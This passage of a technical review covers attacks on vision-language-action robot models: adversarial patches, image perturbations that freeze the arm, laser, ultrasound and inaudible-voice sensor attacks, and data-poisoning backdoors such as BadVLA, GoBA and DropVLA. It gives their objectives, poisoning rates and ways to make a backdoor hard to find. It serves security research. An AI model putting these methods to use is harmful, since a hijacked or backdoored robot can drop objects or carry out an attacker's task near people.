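Wang and colleagues made one set of patches using a version of OpenVLA trained on the simulated LIBERO-Long tasks, and another using a version trained on recordings of real robots. They tested both sets on all four LIBERO suites, with 500 runs per suite, placing the patches where they covered neither the objects nor the arm. OpenVLA failed 23.5 per cent of its tasks with no patch and 28.3 per cent with a patch of random noise. The table gives the results, in per cent, for attacks on all three position components together.

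| Objective | Failures, simulation-made patch | Discrepancy | Failures, patch from real recordings | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain misclassification | 99.5 | 11.4 | 78.8 | 23.8 |
| Largest discrepancy | 100 | 17.9 | 100 | 27.7 |
| Wrong direction | 89.7 | 14.5 | 70.7 | 26.9 |

Failure rate alone can't rank these objectives. When Wang and colleagues attacked only the first position component, plain misclassification and largest discrepancy both made the robot fail 99.8 per cent of its tasks, but the discrepancies were 14.1 and 21.0 per cent respectively. A LIBERO task requires a long series of fairly accurate movements, so moderate errors in most of them are enough to make it fail, and larger errors don't raise the failure rate further.

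The two measures can rank attacks differently. With patches made from real recordings, the wrong-direction objective caused fewer failures than plain misclassification, though it produced movements further from the correct ones. Discrepancy also doesn't account for the sign of the error, so errors that cancel out score the same as errors that add up. Neither measure shows whether the arm hit anything.

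The chosen-value attack worked less well on rotation about the x-axis. With simulation-made patches, setting that rotation to zero made 67.6 per cent of runs fail, compared with more than 99 per cent for any single change of position. Wang and colleagues suggest that this rotation is redundant in some tasks. A gripper that comes straight down on a soup can doesn't need to tilt, so the correct value is already close to zero and the attack changes little. The lower failure rate on the Object suite, 37.4 per cent, is consistent with this explanation.

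Redundancy is probably only part of the explanation. With patches from real recordings, the least effective target was the third change of position (51.0 per cent), which is normally the up-and-down movement that every pick-up needs. Some components may be harder to control through a patch. The most damaging single target in that set was the gripper, at 88.6 per cent.

### How much harm any patch would do

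Wang's random noise added only about five percentage points to the failure rate, which suggests that a patch's mere presence does little harm. Other studies found larger increases. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) also tested noise on OpenVLA in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, and the average failure rate rose from 25.3 to 46.7 per cent. They acknowledge that their patches may sometimes have covered important objects.

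*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a harmless picture as the control. The method alters an ordinary-looking image with an image-generating model, so that the finished patch still looks like something that belongs on a workbench. The unaltered picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5 to 39.5 per cent. After a search that used the model's weights, the altered picture raised it to 100 per cent. The alteration therefore accounts for about 60 points of the 76-point increase.

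Han and colleagues count every failed task as a success for the attack, even though they want the robot to perform one particular action. To separate steering from mere disruption they add a measure called attack precision:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T^{(i)}_{\text{target}}}{T^{(i)}}$$

Here $T^{(i)}$ is the number of steps in run $i$, and $T^{(i)}_{\text{target}}$ is the number of those steps in which the robot did what the attacker chose. If the attacker wants the arm to stand still, a run in which it does so for 90 of 100 steps scores 0.9. A run in which the arm flails and drops the bread scores close to zero, but both runs count equally in the failure rate.

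### Attacking the internal representation

The objectives of Wang and colleagues depend on action bins, which many newer models lack. Xu and colleagues attack an earlier stage. Their method needs the parameters of the image and instruction encoders, but not those of the much larger language model that receives their output, and it needs no knowledge of the robot.

Let $\mathbf{p}_i$ be the encoder's list of numbers for the $i$-th of $N$ small squares of the clean image, $\mathbf{p}'_i$ the list for the same square once the patch is in view, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ the list for the $j$-th of $M$ words. The search maximises a weighted sum of two terms. A contrast term grows when the squares no longer resemble their clean versions:

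$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}'_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the term distinguishes close matches from poor ones. An alignment term grows when the match between image and words changes, as it would if the part of the image that used to fit "cup" no longer did:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\big|\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)-\cos(\mathbf{p}'_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\big|$$

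OpenVLA failed every task under this attack, compared with about 97 per cent of tasks under each of Wang's two untargeted objectives in the same tests. The attack can also be used on models that Wang's objectives don't fit. OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate rose from 2.8 per cent to 64.8 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent under random noise. π0's rose from 14.7 per cent to 46.1 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent under noise. Xu and colleagues also examined OpenVLA's attention weights, which show how much each word draws on each part of the image, and found that they shifted from the arm and the objects to the patch when it was in view.

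The patches often look like pieces of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues noticed this too, and both groups suspect that the training data is the cause. Most recordings show the same few arms from a fixed camera, so a model may learn to rely on anything arm-shaped. Xu and colleagues point out that π0, which trained on wrist-camera images from the start, held up best, but it also differs from OpenVLA in its architecture and how it produces actions, so the comparison can't separate these causes. The two-camera tests are also somewhat artificial, because they added a separate patch to each camera's images, which no single object on the table could reproduce.

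Liu and colleagues put one physical square into both views and attack the opposite end of the model, the last internal representation before the action. If $H_c$ is that representation for the clean images and $H_p$ for the patched ones, one version of their attack maximises the relative distance

$$D = \frac{\|H_p - H_c\|}{\|H_c\|}$$

and another uses the angle between the two. Neither requires the attacker to specify a wrong action, so a single search can cover tasks that call for quite different movements. The target was FastWAM, a world action model. It completed 95.5 per cent of its LIBERO tasks without a patch, 62.3 per cent with a random one, and 35.3 or 32.5 per cent with the optimised patches.

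All of those patches lay under an object that the robot had to handle. With the same optimised patches elsewhere on the table, the success rate was 73 to 86 per cent, so for FastWAM a random square under one of those objects did more harm than an optimised one elsewhere. The squares were also 25 centimetres wide, about the size of a dinner plate, so a person would notice one.

An attacker can also control which part of a task fails by choosing where to place the patch. In six tasks that involved moving two objects, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object. FastWAM completed only one of 120 runs, and in 111 of the 119 failures it had handled the first object correctly. In this test, they compared their patches only with other optimised patches. Since a random square under an object cut FastWAM's success on LIBERO-Long from 93 to 42 per cent, part of the selectivity may come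 from having any unfamiliar patch under the object, optimised or not.

### Making the robot stop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, tried to make the robot do nothing, whatever its user asked. They altered the whole image instead of adding a patch, changing each pixel by less than 2 per cent of its range. A real attacker would therefore first need access to the camera feed. They assumed the attacker knows the model's weights but can't see or alter the instruction.

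Some models have a token that means "stop". The attack uses an image that makes this token the most likely output, which leaves the arm still. In OpenVLA it is a token for doing nothing, and in SpatialVLA, another open model, it is a special token that ends each run of actions. The tests apply the same attack to π0, presumably in a version that outputs tokens, since its flow-matching version has none to attack.

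An image optimised for "put the bowl on the plate" may fail when the user words the request differently. FreezeVLA therefore alternates between two searches:

$$\min_{x'}\ \max_{q\,\in\,\text{Syn}(q_0)}\ \sum_{q}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x',q),\,\text{freeze}\big)$$

The inner search takes a set of instructions $q_0$ and swaps words for synonyms until the model $F$ is as unlikely as possible to freeze. The outer search then adjusts the image $x'$ until the model freezes even with those wordings. The reworded instructions can become nonsense (in one, "scale" became "cable car"), but this doesn't matter because the attacker uses them only to adjust the image. The table gives the percentage of altered images that froze the model when it received the original instruction.

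| Model | Random noise | One practice instruction | Many varied instructions | Many, made resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0 | 20.1 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| OpenVLA | 8.3 | 17.0 | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| π0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 49.1 | 59.8 |

The full method averages 76.2 per cent. Most of the gain over a single instruction comes from using many instructions, and the synonym search adds only 2 to 11 points. These tests were run in simulation with full access to the model's weights.

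Stopping is often the least harmful way for a robot arm above a table to fail, and safety systems deliberately stop robots when something goes wrong. But stopping is dangerous when the situation around the robot keeps changing. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a surgical procedure that halts partway and a vehicle that stops suddenly in traffic. A frozen robot also looks much like one that has finished or is waiting for orders, so people may not step in. Freezing also helps the attack persist, because the camera keeps capturing the same scene if the arm stays still, while a wrong movement would shift the camera and might spoil the altered image's effect.

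### Attackers who know less

The attacks described so far rely on recordings of whole runs, access to the model's weights, or both. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the three objectives) limits the attacker to the first 10 to 40 camera images of a run. The attacker must build a patch from those images and leave it unchanged for the rest of the run. The attacker no longer needs recordings of whole runs but still needs access to the model's weights, because the method uses the model's attention weights and gradients.

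The attack places the patch where the model's attention is strongest in the last available image. The search then has two aims. One is to move the attention for words such as "bowl" away from the bowl. The other is to bend the arm's path, because smooth movements curve gently. For a path $\mathbf{r}(t)$ the curvature is

$$\kappa(t) = \frac{\|\mathbf{r}'(t)\times\mathbf{r}''(t)\|}{\|\mathbf{r}'(t)\|^3}$$

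The researchers extend the observed path in many random directions, pick the extension with the sharpest bend, and optimize the patch to turn the arm that way.

With 30 images, the new method's patches made OpenVLA fail 81.0 per cent of LIBERO runs on average. The largest-discrepancy objective caused 58.9 per cent to fail with the same images, although it causes almost all runs to fail when it has complete recordings. The new method's failure rate fell to about 64 per cent without the attention aim and to 67 per cent without the bending aim. With only 10 images, the full method caused 58.7 per cent of runs to fail. More images didn't always help, because waiting to collect them leaves less of the run to disrupt. The patches caused relatively few failures in the Spatial suite, perhaps because its short, constrained movements let the robot correct small errors before the end.

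One comparison figure is hard to reconcile with earlier results. The largest-discrepancy patch built from 10 images made only 12.0 per cent of LIBERO-Long runs fail, yet OpenVLA fails about 46 per cent of those tasks with no patch. The study may have counted only runs the robot normally completes, in which case its rates aren't directly comparable with those of the other studies.

Calculating a patch took about 50 seconds on a fast graphics card. At OpenVLA's six actions a second, the longest run permitted in the Spatial suite lasts 37 seconds, so the robot would finish before the attacker could print the patch. The method is more practical against a robot that repeats the same job.

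Attackers don't always need the model's weights. One version of Han and colleagues' attack sends altered images to the model and uses only the actions it returns. With patches made in simulation, it made OpenVLA fail 86.0 per cent of its tasks. An ordinary pixel search with the same number of queries reached 42.3 per cent, hardly more than the harmless picture. The attack needs about 200,000 queries per patch and an interface that accepts any image, which a home robot doesn't offer.

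Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used the model's outputs to design the surface of a small ball instead of a flat patch. Placed at random in a simulated workspace, the ball lowered the average success of π0 and RDT, a model for two-armed robots, by 31 to 40 percentage points over 13 tasks. In harder versions of the tasks, with clutter and changing light, success fell from only about 35 per cent to about 2. For RDT on the easier tasks, success fell by 32.3 points when three cameras could see the ball, 26.1 with two and 15.8 with one. The comparison did not include a plain ball, but the weakest optimised surface lowered success by only 8 to 12 points, so the mere presence of a ball probably explains little of the damage.

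### Attacks on the camera and the microphone

An attacker can also leave the scene alone and interfere with the sensor. Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *Phantom Menace*, tested eight such attacks. Five distort the camera's picture directly:

- A laser floods the camera with light.
- A projector adds a false image to the scene or the lens.
- A flickering laser draws coloured stripes across the picture, because many cameras read out an image line by line.
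- Electromagnetic interference with the camera's data connection produces coloured strips.
- The same kind of interference can also cut the picture and join it up wrongly.

The sixth camera attack uses ultrasound to disturb the motion sensor in an image stabiliser, making the stabiliser blur a steady picture. Of the two microphone attacks, one drowns out the user's voice and the other adds a command that people nearby can't hear.

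To interfere with the sensor, the attacker needs the right equipment within range, but needs no knowledge of the model and does not have to search for damaging pixels. Unlike a printed patch, the interference can be switched on and off, so it leaves less to find afterwards.

Lu and colleagues recorded several of these effects on real equipment and took the rest from earlier studies. They added each camera effect to LIBERO's images at three strengths and tested four models. The table shows the average percentage success across the four suites, with the camera attacks at full strength. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens.

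| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Laser blinding | 0.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 | 61.3 |
| Projected image | 39.3 | 93.3 | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| Laser stripes | 5.9 | 83.0 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| Interference strips | 46.3 | 96.1 | 93.2 | 84.1 |
| Cut picture | 2.2 | 66.4 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0.0 | 44.6 | 61.4 | 67.9 |
| Loss of voice | 0.1 | 62.5 | 18.5 | 37.6 |
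| Added voice command | 46.8 | 1.8 | 78.3 | 85.5 |

Attacks that destroy image detail, such as blinding and blur, did far more damage than those that overlay something on a still-readable image. OpenVLA, which uses a single camera, performed much worse under nearly every attack. The other three models also use a wrist camera, and full-strength projection or interference strips barely affected them. At medium strength, most camera attacks had little effect on π0 and π0-FAST. In a test on a physical arm, with ten trials per attack, success rates for most camera attacks were much lower than in simulation.

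The camera attacks usually reduced performance most on the Long suite. Under the strongest blur, π0's success rate on the Long tasks fell from 85.2 to 30.8 per cent, while it completed 82.0 per cent of the Spatial tasks. Errors have more time to build up in the Long tasks, and there are more stages at which the robot can fail. In one exception, laser blinding affected OpenVLA-OFT most on the Object suite, where its success rate fell from 98.4 to 5.6 per cent.

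Removing the user's instruction, by contrast, did the most harm on the Goal suite, where only the instruction specifies the task. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT completed 10.2 per cent of the Goal tasks but 97.6 per cent of the Object tasks, where the scene is enough to identify the task.

The added command to stay still stopped OpenVLA-OFT almost completely but had no apparent effect on π0-FAST. Lu and colleagues link this difference to how closely each model follows language. OpenVLA-OFT has an extra component that ties its vision to the instruction, whereas the two π0 models may have memorised which actions go with which scene. If so, π0-FAST would be just as likely to ignore a genuine order to stop.

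## How poisoned training implants a backdoor

A patch or a laser can disturb a robot even if nobody tampered with its model's training. A backdoor requires such tampering, but triggering it later takes much less effort. A mug left on the table can be enough to make a model that did well in every test start to fail. The attacker plants the backdoor through the same process that taught the robot its ordinary tasks.

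### One set of weights, two behaviours

A poisoned dataset contains clean demonstrations $D_c$, in which someone does the task properly, and altered ones $D_b$, which show the trigger and record the attacker's actions. In AttackVLA, Li and colleagues write the training objective as a clean term plus a backdoor term. When training draws examples at random from the whole dataset, each term also carries a weight equal to its share of the data:

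$$\min_\theta\; -(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D_c}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',a')\sim D_b}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a'\mid x')\big]$$

Here $x$ is a clean input (images and an instruction), $a$ is the correct action, $x'$ is an input that contains the trigger, $a'$ is the action the attacker wants, and $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate.

Both terms depend on the same weights $\theta$, but they need not conflict, because the network can learn one response to scenes with the trigger mug and another to scenes without it. The developer's training code doesn't have to change.

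A LIBERO suite has 500 demonstrations, so an attacker who replaces some of them must alter five for a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, or 20 for the 4 per cent that Li and colleagues used for every backdoor they tested. An attacker who adds demonstrations to $N$ clean ones needs $M = \alpha N/(1-\alpha)$ of them to reach a poisoning rate of $\alpha$. With 500 clean demonstrations, that is about 5 for a rate of 1 per cent and 21 for 4 per cent. Five demonstrations cannot cover the suite's ten tasks, but they still contain several hundred training examples, because a typical recording in the Spatial suite has more than 100 frames.

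The small weight on the backdoor term makes the backdoor harder to implant. When only 1 per cent of the training examples are altered, most of each update to the model's weights serves the clean tasks. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that, under ordinary mixed training, clean and triggered examples pushed the weights in conflicting directions in 68 per cent of cases.

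### Contributing data or running the training

The poisoning rate limits only an attacker who contributes data and leaves the training to others. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called GoBA, in which someone publishes a robot dataset online with a few malicious demonstrations in it. This attacker doesn't know the weights or design of the models that will learn from the data. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes a similarly limited attacker, who can alter a small part of the fine-tuning data but has no access to the model's parameters or the training code.

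Other attackers run the training themselves. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest company that trains models for customers and can add examples, change the loss function and choose which parts of the network to train. The customer receives a model that performs well in ordinary tests.

Huang and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the training, even though they alter only 1 per cent of the demonstrations. Their result therefore doesn't show what someone without that control could achieve by adding five recordings to a public dataset. An attacker who controls the training could use as many altered demonstrations as they liked, but there are reasons to use few. Someone has to record them, and in Huang and colleagues' tests of existing attacks, higher rates often reduced success on clean tasks.

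### How BadVLA separates the trigger from the scene

BadVLA doesn't teach the model any particular wrong action. It has two stages, and the first changes only the perception part of the network, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. (In OpenVLA, this means the projector that passes visual information to the language model.) Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the features of a clean input, $f_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the features that an untouched copy of the model produces for it, and $x'$ the same input with the trigger added. The attacker minimises

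$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\big\|^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big\|f_\theta(x'_i)-f_\theta(x_i)\big\|^2$$

The alignment term, before the minus sign, keeps the features of clean scenes close to what they were before this training. The separation term pushes the features of triggered scenes away from those of clean scenes, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The training reduced the cosine similarity between clean and triggered image features from 0.98, which is nearly identical, to 0.21.

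In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception part of the network and trains the rest on clean demonstrations in the ordinary way, so the parts that choose the movement learn only from the features of clean scenes. When the trigger appears during deployment, those parts receive features unlike any they trained on, and the movements go wrong. The arm typically starts normally and drifts off course as its errors add up, so the failure looks more like clumsiness than an attack.

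*BadVLA* reports results on OpenVLA for three triggers: a block of pixels pasted into the image, a mug and a stick. The success rates without an attack, around 97 per cent, suggest that this was the OFT version, since the original OpenVLA completes only about half of the Long tasks. These are averages over the four LIBERO suites, in per cent:

| Trigger | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | BadVLA's attack success rate |
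|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 95.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 |
| Mug | 96.7 | 1.3 | 97.8 |
| Stick | 95.0 | 1.3 | 96.1 |

The last column uses BadVLA's own formula:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{S_{\text{trig}}}{\hat S_{\text{trig}}}\right)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{\hat S_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

$S_{\text{trig}}$ and $S_{\text{clean}}$ are the backdoored model's success rates with and without the trigger, and the hats mark the same rates for an unpoisoned model. When the trigger was a stick, the backdoored model completed 5.0 per cent of Long suite tasks with it and 93.3 per cent without it, while the unpoisoned model completed 96.7 per cent either way. The formula gives $(1-0.052)\times 0.965$, or 91.5 per cent, whereas the backdoored model's failure rate with the trigger was 95 per cent.

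The difference is small here but large for a broken model. If one counts only failures, a robot that fails every task with or without the trigger has an untargeted attack success rate of 100 per cent. BadVLA's formula gives it zero, because the attacker has ruined the model instead of hiding a backdoor in it. This correction is sensible, but it means BadVLA's figures aren't directly comparable with the failure rates in most other studies.

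Both loss terms and both stages were necessary. Without the separation term, the trigger had almost no effect. Without the alignment term, average success on clean tasks fell to 74.2 per cent, and to 38.3 per cent on the Long suite. Without the second stage, the model completed no tasks.

Huang and colleagues later tested BadVLA as a comparison, at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT failed 75.9 per cent of its tasks when the trigger was present, compared with 5.8 per cent for an unpoisoned model. The effect is strong, but well below the near-total failure reported in the original paper.

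### Why plain poisoning scored zero

*BadVLA* compares its method with two simpler attacks that use plain poisoning, which means training the model on triggered and clean examples together. Whichever of the three triggers was used in training, both attacks produced models that completed no tasks on any suite, even when the trigger was absent. These results are odd because GoBA, DropVLA and BackdoorVLA (the attack that made a robot arm move fried chicken) also rely on plain poisoning, and the models they produce still do their ordinary tasks.

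Random action labels are one possible cause. In one of the two baselines, every triggered image was paired with seven random numbers as its "correct" action, so the model had no consistent behaviour to learn. Random labels may also disrupt training more widely. When a model predicts actions in chunks, the same moment of a demonstration appears in several overlapping chunks, and Xu, Li and colleagues warn that contradictory labels for that moment can make training unstable.

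This can't be the whole explanation, because the other baseline also scored zero and its labels weren't random. They followed a rule, training the model towards an extreme value far from the correct action, much like the largest-discrepancy objective for patches.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, built their own versions of both baselines, which completed between 89.2 and 98.5 per cent of clean tasks, depending on the suite. But they measured this after further training on clean data, which could have repaired a damaged model. Huang and colleagues' tests are more informative because they include plain mixed training on OpenVLA-OFT without later training on clean data. In their version of GoBA, success without the trigger was 15.7 percentage points below the published figures for an unpoisoned model. The lowest success rate was 58.2 per cent, on the Long suite,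 which is a serious loss but still far above zero.

One of *BadVLA*'s own results suggests another cause for the two baselines' zeros. The model that skipped the second stage also completed no clean tasks, although it was never trained on a wrong action. It may not have had enough training on the tasks themselves, and the baselines may have had the same problem. This is a guess, because *BadVLA* gives neither the baselines' poisoning rate nor the length of their training. Whatever the cause, later work shows that data poisoning doesn't always reduce success on clean tasks to zero.

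### One chosen action

BadVLA lets an attacker choose when the robot fails but not what the robot does then. *TMT* (2026), which describes a backdoor detector, distinguishes such disruption from attacks that force a single low-level action and from those that redirect the robot to a new goal.

DropVLA, which first appeared as TabVLA, forces a single action, opening the gripper. The attacker edits an existing demonstration without recording anything new. At a moment when the gripper is holding something, the attacker draws a mark into the camera images and changes the recorded command from "closed" to "open". The edits have to cover consecutive steps so that overlapping action chunks all pair the mark with the "open" command.

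Xu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on 432 demonstrations from the Spatial suite. In the test, the mark appeared once the robot had lifted an object above a set height, and the attack counted as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. The table gives the success rate in per cent (mean ± standard deviation over three training runs).

| Poisoning rate | Visual trigger | Word in the instruction | Both |
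|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7 ± 0.3 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| 1.25% | 99.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 57.3 | 99.7 ± 0.6 |
| 0.31% | 98.7 ± 2.3 | 31.2 ± 53.1 | 98.2 ± 2.8 |

The lowest poisoning rate, 0.31 per cent of 432 demonstrations, works out to 1.3, so it probably means that a single recording was altered. When the trigger was absent, the models backdoored with a visual trigger kept at least 98.5 per cent of the clean model's success rate.

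The averages for the word trigger are misleading. A mean of 66.7 with a standard deviation of 57.3 would result if the backdoor worked almost perfectly in two of the three training runs and not at all in the third. With few altered demonstrations, a word either became a trigger or didn't, whereas a mark in the image worked every time.

DropVLA probably needs so little data because the visual trigger looks the same in every altered image and only one of the seven numbers in the action has to change. The behaviour also carries over to other tasks, since a robot grips things in most of them. On the Goal suite, which the fine-tuning hadn't covered, the visual trigger opened the gripper in 96.3 per cent of the 134 runs in which the robot had lifted an object. The word trigger did so in 0.7 per cent of 138 runs.

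The backdoor depended heavily on where the mark appeared. Changing its shape, size or opacity made no difference, but moving it from the corner to the centre of the image reduced the attack's success rate from 99.5 to 0.5 per cent. This matters because a real object, unlike the digital mark, shifts in the picture whenever the camera moves. On a physical arm, with a small cube as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 4 per cent, the attack succeeded in 20 per cent of 200 trials.

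The reaction time of 0.05 seconds is the length of one action at LIBERO's usual 20 actions a second. A robot that executes chunks of eight actions could react that quickly only if the trigger appeared just before a new prediction. Otherwise, it would probably drop the object a fraction of a second later. The delay would make the attacker's timing less exact but would hardly reduce the danger to anyone underneath.

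### A different object or goal

GoBA makes the robot do an entirely different task when a certain box is on the table. If the user asks it to put the soup in the basket, the robot instead picks up the box and puts it down on the right-hand side. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues trained this behavior with twelve demonstrations for each LIBERO task, which they recorded by steering the simulated arm through the false task themselves. They left the instructions unchanged, so searching the text for strange words would not reveal the poisoned demonstrations.

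They count three outcomes when the box is present. The robot may touch nothing, it may try to do the attacker's task and fail, or it may complete it. With a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the averages over the four suites were as follows, in per cent:

| Measure | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success, unpoisoned model | 94.2 | 76.5 |
| Clean success, backdoored model | 94.9 | 79.6 |
| User's task fails when the box is present | 100.0 | 98.9 |
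| Robot touches nothing | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Robot tries the attacker's task and fails | 3.0 | 37.2 |
| Robot completes the attacker's task | 97.0 | 58.4 |

The attack makes both models fail at almost the same rate, but the last two rows show very different results. OpenVLA nearly always went for the box, but often dropped it or put it in the wrong place. It also fails about a quarter of its ordinary tasks, so its lower score probably reflects how well it handles objects more than how well it learned the backdoor. A test with other trigger objects supports this. When the attacker's task was to pick up a knife, which the researchers had found hard to grasp even when they steered the arm themselves, OpenVLA completed it in 25.6 per cent of runs and tried and failed in 59.0 per cent.

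The attack also changed the model's visual attention. In the unpoisoned OpenVLA, attention for the word "soup" did not fall on a packet of cookies on the table. In a model with the cookies as the trigger, attention for the same word fell on the cookies and stayed there even after the gripper had dropped them. This is consistent with a comparison of false tasks, in which the backdoor worked best when the robot had to pick up the trigger object and move it to a new place (62.3 per cent). When the robot had to pick up the usual object and only the destination changed, it completed the attacker's task in 49.3 per cent of runs and touched nothing in 29.6 per cent.

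Lower poisoning rates weakened GoBA much more than DropVLA. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the robot completed the attacker's task in 84.9 per cent of runs. This fell to 66.5 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent and 22.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. At the 1 per cent rate, only five of the ten tasks had an altered demonstration, and the backdoor worked only in those. The model's learned response to the box apparently did not carry over from one task to another.

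Language-model planners can also carry backdoors that change their goals. In *BEAT*, an object in the scene makes a planner follow a multi-step policy the attacker chose.

### A whole task from five demonstrations

Huang and colleagues try to get a result like GoBA's with a tenth of the poisoning. The attacker has a similar goal, which is to make the robot pick up the trigger object, such as a cup, and put it on a plate, whatever the user asked for. They count the attack as successful only if the robot approaches the cup, grasps it, lifts it and lets go, and the cup then rests on the plate without moving for 12 steps in a row.

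They first repeated GoBA and BackdoorVLA at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent and looked at where the robot went wrong. It approached the trigger object in nearly every run, but about half the GoBA runs failed between lifting the cup and releasing it, and 45 per cent of the BackdoorVLA runs failed between release and stable placement. A few poisoned demonstrations were thus enough to teach the model which object to approach, but not how to complete the task.

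Their own method tackles this in two stages. The first improves the trigger, a three-dimensional object, while the model's weights stay fixed, much like the search for an adversarial patch. It adjusts the trigger's appearance, size and position until the model's attention moves to it from the user's object and the model's predicted actions come closer to the attacker's. The model therefore tends to respond to the trigger before poisoned training begins.

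The second stage protects what the model learns from the few altered demonstrations. The attacker adds two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Clean demonstrations update one adapter, and the altered demonstrations, which contain the trigger, update the other, so the far more numerous clean demonstrations can't overwrite the backdoor. If an update to the backdoor adapter would harm the clean tasks, a correction adjusts it. The attacker then merges both adapters into the model's ordinary weights, which leaves no separate component for a user to find and remove.

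On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA-OFT trained with 495 clean and five altered demonstrations completed the attacker's task in 86.4 per cent of 500 runs with the trigger. Without the trigger, it completed 95.2 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with a published 97.6 per cent for an unpoisoned model. Tests with parts of the method removed show where the gain comes from:

| Trigger | Training | Clean success (%) | Attacker's task completed (%) |
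|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object | Full method | 95.2 | 20.4 |
| Optimised object | One shared adapter | 89.2 | 68.8 |
| Optimised object | Full method | 95.2 | 86.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from optimising the trigger, which adds 66 points. The special training adds about 18 and restores most of the lost clean success. This is worrying for open models because anyone with the weights can optimise a trigger without running the victim's training. Someone who contributes data might be able to do the same, but Huang and colleagues didn't test that kind of attacker.

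The comparison with earlier attacks is somewhat biased towards the new method. At the same poisoning rate and on the same suite, GoBA completed the attacker's task in 7.6 per cent of runs and BackdoorVLA in 14.8 per cent. But both started from OpenVLA's base weights, whereas the new method started from a model already trained on the clean tasks. This earlier training may explain part of the gap, especially in clean success. The new method's 86.4 per cent is also the best of its four results for OpenVLA-OFT; on the Long suite, it reached 68.2 per cent.

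Huang and colleagues also tried the attack on a physical arm run by π0.5. They trained the model on 200 clean and two altered demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the trigger in view, the robot failed the user's task in 72 of 80 trials and completed the attacker's task in 46. Without the trigger, the backdoored model completed the user's task in 48 of 80 trials and an unpoisoned model in 50, a difference that a user would be unlikely to notice.

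## Backdoors that are hard to notice or to remove

A backdoor in an image classifier must be triggered by something in the picture and produce a wrong label. A robot gives an attacker more options because it also senses its own joints, its output is a movement that can go slightly wrong over a second or more, and its owner usually trains the model further before deploying it.

### A trigger in the arm's own pose

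*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's starting pose as the trigger. Many robot policies receive the joint angles together with the images and the instruction, so an unusual set of angles can activate a backdoor just as a visible trigger such as a mug can, without any foreign object on the table. The attacker alters some of the fine-tuning demonstrations so that they start from a slightly different pose and continue with wrong movements.

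The researchers tested five models on the SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm: OpenVLA, π0, SmolVLA and two older imitation-learning methods, ACT and Diffusion Policy. Each of the five tasks, which ranged from pressing a button to inserting a peg, had 100 recorded demonstrations, of which they altered 10 per cent. When the arm started in the trigger pose, it failed in 89.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, and the failure rate was above 90 per cent in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task. BadVLA, which uses a visible trigger, caused failure in only 54 to 76 per cent of trials on the same tasks. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to changes in light and viewpoint, which alter how an object looks but don't affect joint sensor readings.

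The headline figures probably overstate the backdoor's effect. They include every failure, and ACT already failed 21.4 per cent of its pick-and-place trials without the trigger. A new starting pose can also make an unpoisoned model fail, as it did in LIBERO-Plus. The main results give no failure rate for an unpoisoned model that starts in the trigger pose, so they don't separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the pose. Guo and colleagues also propose the method as a watermark, which a dataset's owner could use to check whether someone had trained a model on the data. When they put the arm into a series of candidate poses, the model reacted most strongly to the correct one 97.3 per cent of the time, which indicates that its reaction was specific to that pose.

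In LIBERO, the pose trigger lost most of its advantage over visible triggers. Against π0, its attack success rate was 82 to 89 per cent, compared with 83 to 89 per cent for BadVLA. The results for ACT and Diffusion Policy on the Long suite are hard to explain. Without the trigger, they failed 51.7 and 53.9 per cent of tasks, yet their attack success rates were only 45.7 and 43.2 per cent. If every failure counts as a successful attack, the trigger did not make either policy fail more often on that suite.

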